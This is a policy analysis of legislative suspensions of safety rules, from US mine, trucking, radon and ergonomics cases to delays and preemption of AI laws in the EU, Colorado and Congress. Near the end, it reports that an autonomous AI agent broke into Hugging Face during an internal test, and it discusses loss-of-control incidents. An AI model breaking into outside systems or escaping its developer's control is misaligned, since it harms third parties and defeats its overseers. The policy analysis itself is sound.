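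The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) wanted to reduce very long working weeks for truckers, which raise the risk of crashes and chronic illness. The U.S. Department of Transportation cited a study of 106 drivers over nearly 415,000 miles. FMCSA's head, Anne Ferro, said the study supported two nights of rest for the small share of truckers who average up to 70 hours a week. Trucking companies objected to the night-time requirement. Senator Susan Collins of Maine, who led the effort to suspend the limits, argued that they pushed trucks onto the road in the morning rush hour.

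Congress suspended both limits in the spending law of December 16, 2014, and the older restart rule applied in the meantime. CCJ, a trucking magazine, reported that the limits would not return until FMCSA completed a study and could show Congress that they did more good than the old rule. But FMCSA wrote in a notice that enforcement would stay suspended until the Secretary of Transportation sent Congress the final report. Under that condition, the limits might have returned whatever the study found.

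In December 2016, before the report was ready, Congress put another suspension into a spending bill, which the Associated Press (2016) called a victory for the trucking industry. The law also added outcomes that the limits would have to improve. The news agency found drivers divided. Bill Varnado of Georgia liked the sleep requirement, while George Lafferty of Illinois said, "A driver should know when he's fatigued or not."

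#### The study

FMCSA's *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Restart Study* (2017), its report to Congress, describes how researchers followed 235 drivers from 95 companies from March to September 2015. The drivers worked their normal routes and took their usual breaks for up to five months. The data included 3,287 restarts, and 181 drivers completed all five months, according to the final report, *Commercial Motor Vehicle (CMV) Driver Restart Study*. Electronic logs recorded working hours, wrist devices recorded sleep, and cameras in the cab recorded safety-critical events, which included crashes, near-crashes, hard braking, swerving and speeding. Drivers also took a three-minute reaction test on a phone several times a day.

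| Average by type of restart | 1 night | 2 nights | More than 2 nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical events per 100 hours of driving | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Hours worked per duty day | 10.20 | 10.11 | 9.98 |
| Reaction speed on duty days (3.8 or more is good) | 3.79 | 3.79 | 3.77 |
| Hours slept per duty day | 6.48 | 6.59 | 6.59 |
| Hours slept per day during the restart | 8.86 | 8.83 | 8.32 |

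Drivers were no less safe after one night off than after two. Taking restarts less than a week apart also made no difference to safety, with 0.36 events per 100 hours against 0.37. Drivers worked about 13 minutes a day longer after one night off than after more than two, a statistically significant difference. They also rated their sleep during the break slightly better with two nights. Jones reported in FleetOwner that the researchers considered these modest differences unrelated to alertness on duty.

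FMCSA concluded that the study could not "demonstrate conclusively" that the 2013 limits brought a greater net benefit. It decided not to reopen the study to test the outcomes Congress had added. In March 2017 it restored the older rule (FMCSA, *Commercial Motor Vehicle (CMV) Driver Restart Study Frequently Asked Questions*, 2017) and said it would not enforce either limit.

The study is good evidence that two nights off do little for the average driver, since a large effect would probably have shown up in the reaction tests. The evidence is weaker for the drivers the limits were meant to protect. Ferro had defended the limits for the few who work close to 70 hours a week, but the study recruited a cross-section of the industry, so its averages would understate any benefit to that minority. Drivers also chose their own breaks, and may have taken a single night off when they already felt rested.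 Crashes are rare, too, and at the rates in the table, the 140,671 hours of driving would have produced only about 500 safety-critical events, many of which may have been nothing worse than hard braking.

Congress had required evidence in favor of the new limits, so an inconclusive result removed them. If it had instead asked FMCSA to show that the old rule was just as safe, the new limits might have stayed in force with the same results.

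### Radon in drinking water

Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock and soil, can build up in houses and cause lung cancer. Most indoor radon comes straight from the ground, but some comes from well water. In 1991 EPA proposed limiting radon in public water supplies to 300 picocuries per litre. Water suppliers complained that they would spend a great deal to remove a small part of the hazard. In the mid-1990s Congress used spending laws to keep EPA from finishing the rule.

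In 1996 Congress amended the Safe Drinking Water Act to replace those temporary bans with a schedule. EPA had to withdraw its proposed radon limit, get a risk assessment from the National Academy of Sciences, publish an analysis of costs and benefits, propose a new rule by August 1999, and issue it a year later. Congress also allowed a looser limit for states and water systems that ran programmes to reduce radon in indoor air.

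The academy estimated that radon in water caused about 170 cancer deaths a year, compared with nearly 20,000 from all indoor radon. EPA proposed the new rule in November 1999, three months late. The proposal kept the limit of 300 but allowed 4,000 for systems covered by an indoor air programme. EPA never issued the final rule, which was due in August 2000. Congress had set no default limit to apply if EPA missed that deadline, so nothing changed for water suppliers.

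The United States still has no federal limit on radon in drinking water, 30 years after Congress ordered a replacement. Some states recommend limits, and EPA advises people to test the air in their homes. Money spent on reducing radon in indoor air would save more lives than the same money spent on water, so the industry's objection was reasonable. But Congress had addressed it by allowing the looser limit, and EPA didn't finish that part either.

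### Ergonomics

OSHA began work on an ergonomics standard in the early 1990s to reduce injuries from lifting, repetitive work and awkward postures. Congress used appropriations riders to bar it from issuing even a proposal in fiscal 1995 and 1996, left the ban out for fiscal 1997, and restored it for fiscal 1998. The riders set no conditions for OSHA to meet and expired with the funding they were attached to. Congress had already let OSHA continue drafting by the time the last one expired on September 30, 1998. Meanwhile, workers depended on OSHA's general duty clause and any state rules, such as the ergonomics standard California adopted in 1997. The general duty clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards even where no specific standard applies.

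For fiscal 1999 Congress paid the National Academy of Sciences to review the research instead of banning the ergonomics rule again. Wilson and Shanahan had argued in 1995 that there was too little science to support a broad standard, so the review addressed the main objection to the rule. Without waiting for the review, OSHA proposed the standard in November 1999 and published the final rule on November 14, 2000, a week after the presidential election. Employers would have had to set up a prevention programme once a worker reported a qualifying injury, and to protect most of that worker's pay during restricted work or time off. OSHA estimated costs of $4.5 billion a year and benefits of $9.1 billion. Business groups put the costs many times higher.

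The academy published its review in January 2001 and found that workplace changes can reduce these injuries, but it did not assess whether OSHA's rule was sound. Congress still cancelled the standard in March with a disapproval resolution, which passed the Senate by 56 votes to 44 and the House by 223 to 206. President Bush signed it on March 20, when the rule had been in effect for nine weeks and employers did not yet have to comply with most of it. In 2002 OSHA turned to voluntary guidelines and occasional citations under the general duty clause, and it has not proposed another standard for these injuries.

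### What separated the rules that came back

| Rule | What Congress suspended | End condition | Protection meanwhile | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine training | Spending on training rules at about 10,200 mines | None until 1998, then a new rule by September 30, 1999 | Unenforced rules that some operators followed | 21 years, to October 2000 | A more flexible rule, still in place |
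| Organ allocation | The rule's effective date | Fixed dates, with a study alongside | The network's existing policies | 22 months, to March 2000 | A revised rule in force |
| Saccharin | Any ban based on existing studies | Fixed dates, extended seven times | Warning label | 24 years, to May 2002, with a gap of 13 months | Evidence cleared saccharin, and the FDA dropped the ban |
| Truck restarts | Two limits on the 34-hour restart | A study showing a net benefit | The older restart rule | 27 months, to March 2017 | The study showed no benefit, and the limits never returned |
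| Radon in water | The 1991 proposal, which EPA had to withdraw | A new rule by August 2000 | No federal limit | 30 years so far | No rule |
| Ergonomics | Issuing any proposed or final standard | End of each fiscal year | General duty clause and state rules | Three of the four fiscal years from 1995 to 1998 | A rule in 2000, cancelled in 2001 |

Only the suspensions of the mine training and organ allocation rules ended with a lasting safety rule. For saccharin and truck restarts, research did not support the suspended rule, which is a reasonable way for a suspension to end. The National Academy of Sciences found risks from radon and ergonomic hazards, but there is still no rule for either.

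Congress ordered or paid for research in every case except mine training, so research alone does not explain why the outcomes differed. The organ study helped the department improve its rule, but the rule was going to return regardless. The ergonomics study supported prevention, but Congress cancelled the standard two months later.

Congress gave both MSHA and EPA a deadline for a final rule, with no penalty for missing it, so the deadline does not explain why MSHA finished on the day it was due while EPA is 26 years late. One likely reason is that mining companies and unions had agreed on a draft before MSHA began, whereas water suppliers and EPA never reached a similar agreement. Mine operators may also have feared going without a new rule, because the 1978 training rules were still on the books and would have become enforceable again if Congress had dropped the rider. Water suppliers faced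 no such risk, because Congress had made EPA withdraw its proposal, and they had no limit to meet if EPA did nothing.

The default also explains the organ case. The rule would take effect on a set date, so its opponents had to win a new vote for each delay. After the one-year postponement, they could get only a few more weeks and then 90 days. In the truck case, the limits would not apply by default, and in the end nobody had to vote to get rid of them.

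The third difference is who controlled the executive branch when the suspension ended. The Clinton administration wanted both the organ rule and the mine training rule and was still in office to issue them. The fates of the ergonomics rule and the truck limits were decided just after a Republican president had replaced a Democrat. A similar change in administration came only months after EPA missed the radon deadline.

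Copeland describes a seventh case that fits this explanation. Congress barred the Interior Department from tightening its rules for hardrock mines on public land, such as gold and copper mines, while the National Research Council studied the subject. The study arrived about two months late, in September 1999. Congress then allowed a new rule as long as it was "not inconsistent" with the study. The department published one in November 2000, and it took effect on January 20, 2001, the day President Bush took office. By October the new administration had replaced it with a version that dropped some of the requirements.

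Six or seven cases cannot show which of these factors matters most, because the factors tend to occur together. An industry that expects the old rule to return has more reason to negotiate, and an agency that wants a rule is more likely to ask Congress for permission to write one.

### Why suspensions persist

If a suspension has no end date or is renewed with each budget, the rule's supporters need a new vote to end it, and they can rarely get a vote on a single rider.

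The people a suspension protects know who they are, while most of the people it harms do not. A quarry owner can work out what training would cost, which MSHA put at about $1,900 a year for an untrained mine with five or fewer workers, and his trade association can explain this to congressional staff every year. The miners who will die next year for lack of training cannot know it. More than 30 people a year died at the exempt mines, but those deaths were spread across thousands of sites. In April 2010 an explosion killed 29 people at a single coal mine in West Virginia, and within weeks federal regulators were calling for stronger safety measures, HealthDay reported.

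Firms also adapt to the absence of a rule by not hiring trainers or setting up records, so a suspension becomes more disruptive to end the longer it lasts. MSHA had to allow a year before its new rule applied, mainly because many small operators had limited training programmes or none. Most commenters on the timing wanted a year, though one asked for two.

The agency's priorities shift as well. Officials barred from working on a subject are assigned to something else, and a later administration that wants the rule has to rebuild the expertise before it can propose anything. EPA could have issued its radon rule after 2000, and OSHA could have proposed a new, sufficiently different ergonomics standard, but both agencies had other work with better prospects.

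When a long suspension ends, it is usually because its beneficiaries want something settled or because power changes hands. From fiscal 2000 to 2003, Congress blocked EPA from raising the fees it charges pesticide makers to set limits on residues in food. Congress stopped only after writing a new fee schedule into law in January 2004. Changes of power end suspensions faster. Copeland cites a count by the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife, which found an average of nearly 50 anti-environmental riders a year from 1998 to 2000, when a Republican Congress faced President Clinton, and 23 in 2001, when a Republican was in the White House. As with the Kyoto riders, the blocked rules did not necessarily come back.

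## Have legislatures already delayed AI rules in this way?

Legislatures have already delayed AI rules, but none of the delays exactly matches the older American cases. The European Union postponed duties in its AI Act before they took effect. Colorado postponed its AI law, then replaced it before it took effect. Members of Congress have tried to freeze state AI laws, so far without success.

The AI cases differ from the older ones mainly in who wrote the rule. In the disputes over mine training and ergonomics, a federal agency wrote the requirements and Congress restrained the agency. In the EU and Colorado, the legislature wrote most of the duties into the law and gave them a start date, so they would have taken effect without any action by a regulator. Companies that wanted more time needed a new law before that date.

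### The EU postpones its high-risk rules

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, with different start dates for different parts. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, began in February 2025, and duties for makers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The heaviest duties fall on makers of "high-risk" systems. They must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that a system complies before they sell it. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. They were due to start a year later for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts.

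The Act sets out these requirements in general terms, and Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to turn them into technical standards. If a company follows an official standard, regulators must presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. Without one, the company has to decide for itself what counts as, say, adequate accuracy, and defend its reading to a regulator. The European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted the standards in 2025, but the two bodies had not finished them by the end of the year.

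On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties until it decided that companies had enough support to comply, counting standards, other technical specifications and its own guidelines. The duties would start six months after that decision for the sensitive uses and twelve months after it for the regulated products. They would start no later than December 2, 2027, for the sensitive uses and August 2, 2028, for the products, even if the Commission had made no decision. The longest possible delay was therefore 16 months for the first group and 12 for the second.

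This proposal was very close to a suspension "until new regulations are issued", because it would have delayed the duties until technical rules were written. Congress similarly made the American limit on radon in drinking water depend on a new rule, but it set no default, and the rule was never issued. The European proposal had long-stop dates, when the duties would have applied even if standards bodies had not finished their work.

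The European Parliament and the governments of the member states dropped the Commission's trigger and made the two long-stop dates the actual start dates, so that companies would know in advance when the duties would begin. Under the trigger, a company might have had only six months' notice, and nobody could have predicted when the Commission would find the support adequate. With fixed dates, the duties can no longer start early, but the public probably loses little. To start the duties for sensitive uses before December 2027, the Commission would have had to make its decision before June 2027.

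The negotiators reached agreement in May 2026. The law came into force on July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. The law also added bans, which apply from December 2, 2026, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

#### The arguments over the delay

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published a letter asking for a two-year pause, complaining that the rules were unclear and overlapping. Their best argument was that a company that builds a hiring tool to its own reading of the Act may have to rebuild it when the standard arrives. Small companies have the most to lose, since they can least afford lawyers to interpret the Act.

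In November more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the Commission's wider package of changes to digital law. Critics of the delay said that the high-risk duties cover uses in which a faulty system can deprive someone of a job, a loan or their liberty. They also distrusted the link to standards, because many of the experts on the standards committees come from companies that the Act regulates. If the duties had started only when the standards were ready, those companies would have gained from slow progress on the committees. The fixed dates remove that incentive, although companies can still ask for another postponement if the standards are late again.

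A delay can also have permanent effects. Under the 2024 Act, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start must comply only if their makers later change the design significantly. The Commission's proposal moved this cut-off along with the start date. A company that sells a hiring tool in early 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design after the duties begin without ever meeting them.

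In the meantime, Europeans are still protected by the parts of the AI Act that already apply and by older laws on product safety, discrimination and data protection. Data protection law lets people ask for human review of some important decisions made entirely by computer. But none of these laws requires the maker of a hiring tool to show that the tool is accurate before selling it.

The European law fits the definition of a legislative suspension fairly well, since the legislature postponed the duties and left their text in place. But nobody lost a protection they already had, and no agency has to issue anything before the duties start. The law is closest to the organ allocation case, in which Congress kept moving the effective date of a rule that would otherwise have taken effect automatically.

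### Colorado postpones its AI law, then replaces it

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the first comprehensive state AI law in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems that help make important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans or housing. The law required developers of these systems, and the businesses that use them ("deployers"), to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by algorithm. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year and report any discrimination they discovered to the state's attorney general within 90 days. The duties were to start on February 1, 2026. The attorney general could write regulations but did not have to, so the duties did not depend on them.

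#### The delay

Legislators postponed the law in a special session in August 2025. They introduced a bill on August 25, and Polis signed it three days later, according to Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* replaces "February 1, 2026" with "June 30, 2026" in 20 places and otherwise changes a few words of drafting. It adds no transparency measures, although its official title says it will "increase transparency for algorithmic systems".

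This act is the clearest example in this section of a legislative suspension. It set a fixed end date, required no study or regulation, and provided no substitute protection. The end date fell just after the legislature's 2026 regular session, so legislators had one more chance to rewrite the law before it applied.

A bipartisan committee recommended a narrower law, and Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14, 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the EU's May agreement to delay its own AI Act among the pressures that led to the committee. That is unlikely, because the EU reached the agreement only days before Polis signed a bill based on the committee's work. The European Commission's proposal for the delay had been public since November, though, and may have had some influence.

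The new act dropped the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes, the annual impact assessments and the 90-day reports, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). It keeps or adds duties that apply to individual decisions:

- A deployer must tell people that it uses automated technology in a decision that affects them.
- If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the technology's role and the person's rights.
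- The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as that is "commercially reasonable".
- Developers must give deployers documentation on how to use the technology and what its known limits are.

These duties start on January 1, 2027, eleven months after the original date. The legislature replaced the law it had delayed in August 2025 before that law took effect. Whether the public lost by this depends on how much the dropped duties would have achieved. The dropped annual impact assessments might have caught a biased system before it rejected anybody, but the new right to human reconsideration is one that a rejected applicant can use directly. Since the 2024 duties never applied, there is no evidence of how well they would have worked.

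#### The pause in enforcement

Colorado also has a pause on enforcement that comes from a court order, not the legislature. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued the attorney general, Phil Weiser, over the 2024 act, and the US Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. On April 27 the court issued an order that both sides had requested. It bars Weiser from starting an investigation or any other enforcement over violations of the 2024 act "or replacement legislation" until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. Weiser also confirmed that he would not enforce the original act over the summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026).

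The Colorado order is broader than a typical limitation rider, which normally leaves violations open to penalties later. As Jones Walker describes it, the order covers every violation that occurs before the pause ends, so the attorney general could never pursue those cases. The order also matters more because only the attorney general can enforce the act. People harmed by the technology cannot sue under the act, but they can still sue under state and federal discrimination law. The 2026 act confirms that developers and deployers can be liable under the state discrimination law.

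The order does not end until the court rules on a motion that only xAI can file, and Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that there is no guarantee xAI will file it. The deadline for filing is 28 days after the state adopts its final regulations. If xAI missed it, Weiser or his successor would presumably have to ask the court to lift the order.

#### The attorney general's regulations

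Colorado's 2026 legislature gave the regulator a deadline, which Congress failed to do for truck drivers' sleep apnoea. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires the attorney general to adopt rules by January 1, 2027, on the explanations people receive after an adverse decision and on their rights to correction and review. He may also write rules on the rest of the law, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026).

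Lawyers disagreed about what would happen if the attorney general missed the deadline. Davis Polk (2026) told its clients that the act would take effect on January 1 "provided" that he finished the required rules by then. On that reading, the legislature had suspended its new law until the regulator acted, so a slow regulator could have delayed it. Jones Walker treats January 1 as the compliance date regardless. This reading fits the text better, because the sections that create the duties and order the rules do not make the date depend on the rules being finished.

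Weiser's department adopted the rules in time, on November 19, about six months after the act was signed. It had collected informal comments until July 13, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026). It then published proposed rules on August 11 and a revised draft on October 6, and held a hearing on October 26. The legislature had set both a deadline for the rules and a start date for the duties, so slow rulemaking would have hurt the businesses that wanted clear rules.

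Those businesses still asked for more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state, on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, to wait at least twelve months after publishing the final rules before applying them. Otherwise, companies would see the final text only weeks before they had to comply. If the state refused, the Chamber wanted a grace period or staged dates that put the most important duties first. Weiser's department offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that this promise would not bind future decisions and that nobody had defined the phrase. He has a point, because Weiser's second and last term ends in January 2027 and his successor could drop the promise.

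But delaying the regulations would not have delayed the act itself, because only the legislature can change the act's start date. Companies would have had to follow the act starting January 1 without the rules that explain it. Crenshaw seems to have expected this objection, since the Chamber wanted the department, if it could not lawfully grant an extension, to admit this on the record and write its enforcement promise into the rules.

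Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, asked for tougher rules, and EPIC testified at the hearing. The Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that much of the testimony was about when a computer's output "materially influences" a decision. That definition determines how many decisions the act covers, so a narrow one could weaken the law more than a short delay would. The adopted rules do require a company that refuses human review as commercially unreasonable to support its refusal with specific evidence, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

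As of December 2026, the act is about to take effect. Companies will have a legal duty from January 1, but the attorney general will almost certainly be unable to act on violations that day. The rules become final 20 days after publication. xAI has until December 17 to file its motion if its 28 days began on November 19, or until some time in January if they begin when the rules become final. Either way, the court must then hear both sides and rule, and another 14 days must pass.

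### Congress tries to freeze state AI laws

Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, differs from the suspensions in the earlier cases because Congress would be stopping laws that other legislatures passed. If Colorado's legislature postpones its own act, it can reverse that decision in the next session, but if Congress froze the act, Colorado could only lobby Congress or go to court. Most of the affected state laws are also statutes rather than agency regulations, so no regulator could end the freeze by writing a better rule.

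A temporary freeze still resembles a suspension, because a preempted state law normally stays on the books and becomes enforceable again when the preemption ends. A freeze on new laws also works like the moratorium on cigarette warnings, which stopped the Federal Trade Commission from acting for a fixed number of years.

#### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have frozen most state AI laws for ten years. States could not have enforced laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). They could have kept laws that made AI easier to use. The Senate's rules for budget bills bar provisions that have little to do with money, so senators rewrote the freeze as a condition on federal broadband funding. Negotiators then cut the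 freeze to five years, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Supporters of the moratorium feared that companies would have to follow different rules in every state. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, agreed that this could happen but thought the states might instead converge on similar rules. They described three bills on the most advanced models, all of which would have required developers to publish their safety plans. New York's legislature had passed its bill the month before, and the governor had not yet decided on it. The other two were still before legislatures in California and Michigan. California and New York have since enacted theirs. A ten-year freeze would have stopped both states from enforcing them until 2035.

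The public would have received very little in return. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the moratorium would have replaced the state laws "with essentially nothing". General laws, such as those on fraud, would still have covered AI companies, but Congress had no AI safety law ready to replace the state ones.

#### The defence bill

In late 2025 House leaders considered adding preemption to the defence bill that Congress passes every year, the same tactic that sponsors of riders use with spending bills. Members of both parties objected, and the leaders dropped the idea in December before any text came to a vote.

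A few days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so he told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. According to Jones Walker, the department's request to join xAI's case in Colorado is the kind of challenge the order provides for. Congress had failed to freeze Colorado's law, but the lawsuit led to the pause in enforcement less than five months after the order.

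#### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could keep their general laws and their laws on how people sell or use AI after its release. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) calls this the "federalization" of state laws in its contents list. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* notes that the bill does not distinguish this term from preemption.

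Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft includes federal rules to replace the state laws. The largest frontier developers would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a federal licence, to check their work.

| | 2025 moratorium | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| State laws frozen | Most laws that restrict AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models |
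| Length | Ten years, later cut to five | Three years |
| State laws that still apply | General laws and laws that help AI | General laws and laws on the release and use of AI |
| Federal rules on catastrophic risk | None | Published safety plans, incident reports and outside audits |
| Federal rules on child safety | None | None |

Supporters and critics of the draft disagree about how many state laws it would freeze. Trahan's office listed the laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois, a California law on training data, and part of another on labelling AI content. Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI safety, expects courts to apply the freeze to more laws. The draft defines development as everything a developer does to a model before releasing it, including training and safety testing, and courts usually look at what a state law does in practice. In 2012 the Supreme Court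 struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it effectively told slaughterhouses how to operate, which only the federal government may do. Similarly, a state law on how chatbots talk to children could be blocked if a company had to retrain its model to comply.

Bullock also lists Colorado's new act among the laws that the draft would "almost certainly" preempt. That seems too strong for most of the act. Its duties on notice, explanation and human review fall on businesses that use the technology, and the draft's exception for post-release activity seems to protect such duties. The developer's duty to supply documentation is more likely to be preempted, since a developer may have to plan for it while building the system.

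Developers would also have up to a year after enactment to hire an auditor under the federal rules. The Commerce Department would first have 60 days to set up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as a statutory body and another three months to appoint its director. The centre would then have to write the licensing rules and license the auditors, possibly in as little as seven months. If the preemption began on enactment, Illinois could not enforce its own audit law while developers waited for federal auditors.

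Congress could lengthen the gap through its control of funding. The draft authorises $100 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2029, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money in separate spending laws. A later Congress could refuse, or use a limitation rider to stop the centre from writing its licensing rules. State laws would stay frozen anyway, because the preemption clause, as Bullock and the Future of Privacy Forum describe it, would not depend on whether the centre did its work.

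Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turns the current floor on state AI laws into a federal ceiling. Bullock disagrees with opponents who see little value in the federal rules, because a federal department could set minimum standards for safety plans and auditors. Illinois cannot do this as well because its law gives no agency explicit power to write the rules. He calls the draft the best federal framework yet for advanced AI, but thinks passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. He worries most about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as AI becomes more capable and its risks harder to deny. He would support a version that displaced only the state laws that the federal rules directly replace.

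The tech industry group NetChoice generally supports the effort but objects to what it calls the draft bill's "aggressive auditing regime". If Congress weakened the audits without narrowing the preemption clause, the bill would come closer to the 2025 moratorium.

The draft's sponsors set a fixed end date, as the EU did. But the new centre's legal powers would also end three years after enactment, so the federal audits would lapse at about the time the states regained their powers. States would then need staff to enforce laws they had not used for three years, and developers could ask Congress to extend the freeze. Congress has made a temporary limit on the states permanent before, with cigarette advertising.

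## What would a suspension do to a frontier AI safety law?

The Great American AI Act was only a discussion draft, but its sponsors soon turned part of it into a bill. On July 23, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will expire if it has not become law by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends.

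The bill is still detailed enough to test. Suppose Congress had passed it as introduced and then put this invented rider into a spending law:

> None of the funds made available by this or any other Act may be used by the Department of Commerce to issue or enforce regulations under section 3 of the FRONTIER Act until a further study of those regulations is complete.

The rider sets no deadline for the study and leaves open who must do it. If Congress passed the rider before Commerce had written the regulations, the study could examine only drafts. Like other annual riders, this one would presumably expire on September 30, even if nobody had started the study.

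How much it mattered to a company would depend on the company's size, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts developers in three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
- A large frontier developer has also, over the past 36 months, taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
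- A very large frontier developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

Each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it. The bill is about catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a listed kind of conduct, such as a model helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

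### A rider on the regulations

Section 3 gives the rulemaking power to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must issue three sets of regulations by notice and comment within 180 days of enactment. They cover the minimum content of developers' safety plans, the licensing of IVOs, and the criteria for deciding when a change to a model or plan is large enough to trigger new duties.

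#### The outside assessment stops

The IVO's assessment depends on the regulations more than any other duty in the bill. A very large developer must hire an IVO within a year of the day the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client. Without licensing rules there can be no licence, so the year would never begin. The bill has no fallback date, which was also the flaw in Congress's order to replace the radon limit.

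Even without a rider, the first report could arrive two years after enactment, plus however long licensing takes. The rules can take 180 days, developers have up to a year after the first licence, and an IVO must report at least every six months. A rider lasting one fiscal year could add a third year.

Under a suspension, the public would lose the only outside opinion on whether a developer's precautions are good enough. An IVO has to judge whether the developer's safety plan, and its conduct under that plan, keep the model's catastrophic risk below its expected benefits. The bill also requires an annual audit, but the auditor only checks whether the company followed its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass every audit.

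If Congress passed the rider after the first licence was issued, the year would already be running, so the largest developers would still have to hire a licensed IVO. But Commerce could not enforce the conflict-of-interest rules and probably could not revoke the licence of an IVO that broke them. Under the bill, a licensed IVO is immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. An IVO that had lost its independence could therefore keep its licence and its immunity, though victims could still sue it for wilful misconduct.

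#### The plan, the audit and the model reports continue

Section 4 requires a large developer, within a year of enactment, to publish and follow a safety plan, which the bill calls a frontier AI framework, and to hire an outside auditor. These duties apply whether or not Commerce issues any regulations. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial stake in the developer, but does not need a federal licence.

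The plan would probably be thinner without the regulations. Section 4 requires a developer to explain how it sets risk thresholds, tests its models against them, secures its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and responds to incidents. It lets the developer choose the thresholds. The regulations are supposed to set minimum requirements, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the plans as "conforming to" them. But section 4 does not require a plan to conform to them, and its penalties cover only violations of section 4. A developer could therefore dispute the minimum requirements in court even if Congress never passed a rider.

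Before or when it releases a new model, every frontier developer must also publish a report on the model's uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Because the bill has no delayed start date, this duty would apply as soon as the president signed it. The duty also covers a "substantial modification" of an existing model. Without the regulations, a developer would have to apply the bill's general definition of that term, which is a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new risk assessment. Some of the bill's cross-references also point to lettered subsections that the definitions section does not have. Regulations could clear up these errors, but under the rider a court would have to.

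#### Incident reports need a working channel

A developer must tell Commerce about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it happened. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during an internal test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, so a developer would probably have to report such an event as a loss of control, although the bill does not define that term.

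The developer must submit its report through a channel that section 4 requires Commerce to set up within 180 days. The rider bars only regulations under section 3, so Commerce could still open the channel. But section 3 also lets the Under Secretary regulate the format of reports, and an official who feared violating the Antideficiency Act might hesitate to publish even a form. I expect Commerce's lawyers would approve a simple online form, because an instruction page is not a regulation.

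#### State attorneys general may lose their power to sue

The US Attorney General can sue a developer for up to $1 million for each violation of section 4, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A rider that names only Commerce would not stop the Justice Department from suing. State attorneys general can seek the same penalties, but only if they have opted in to receive developers' reports.

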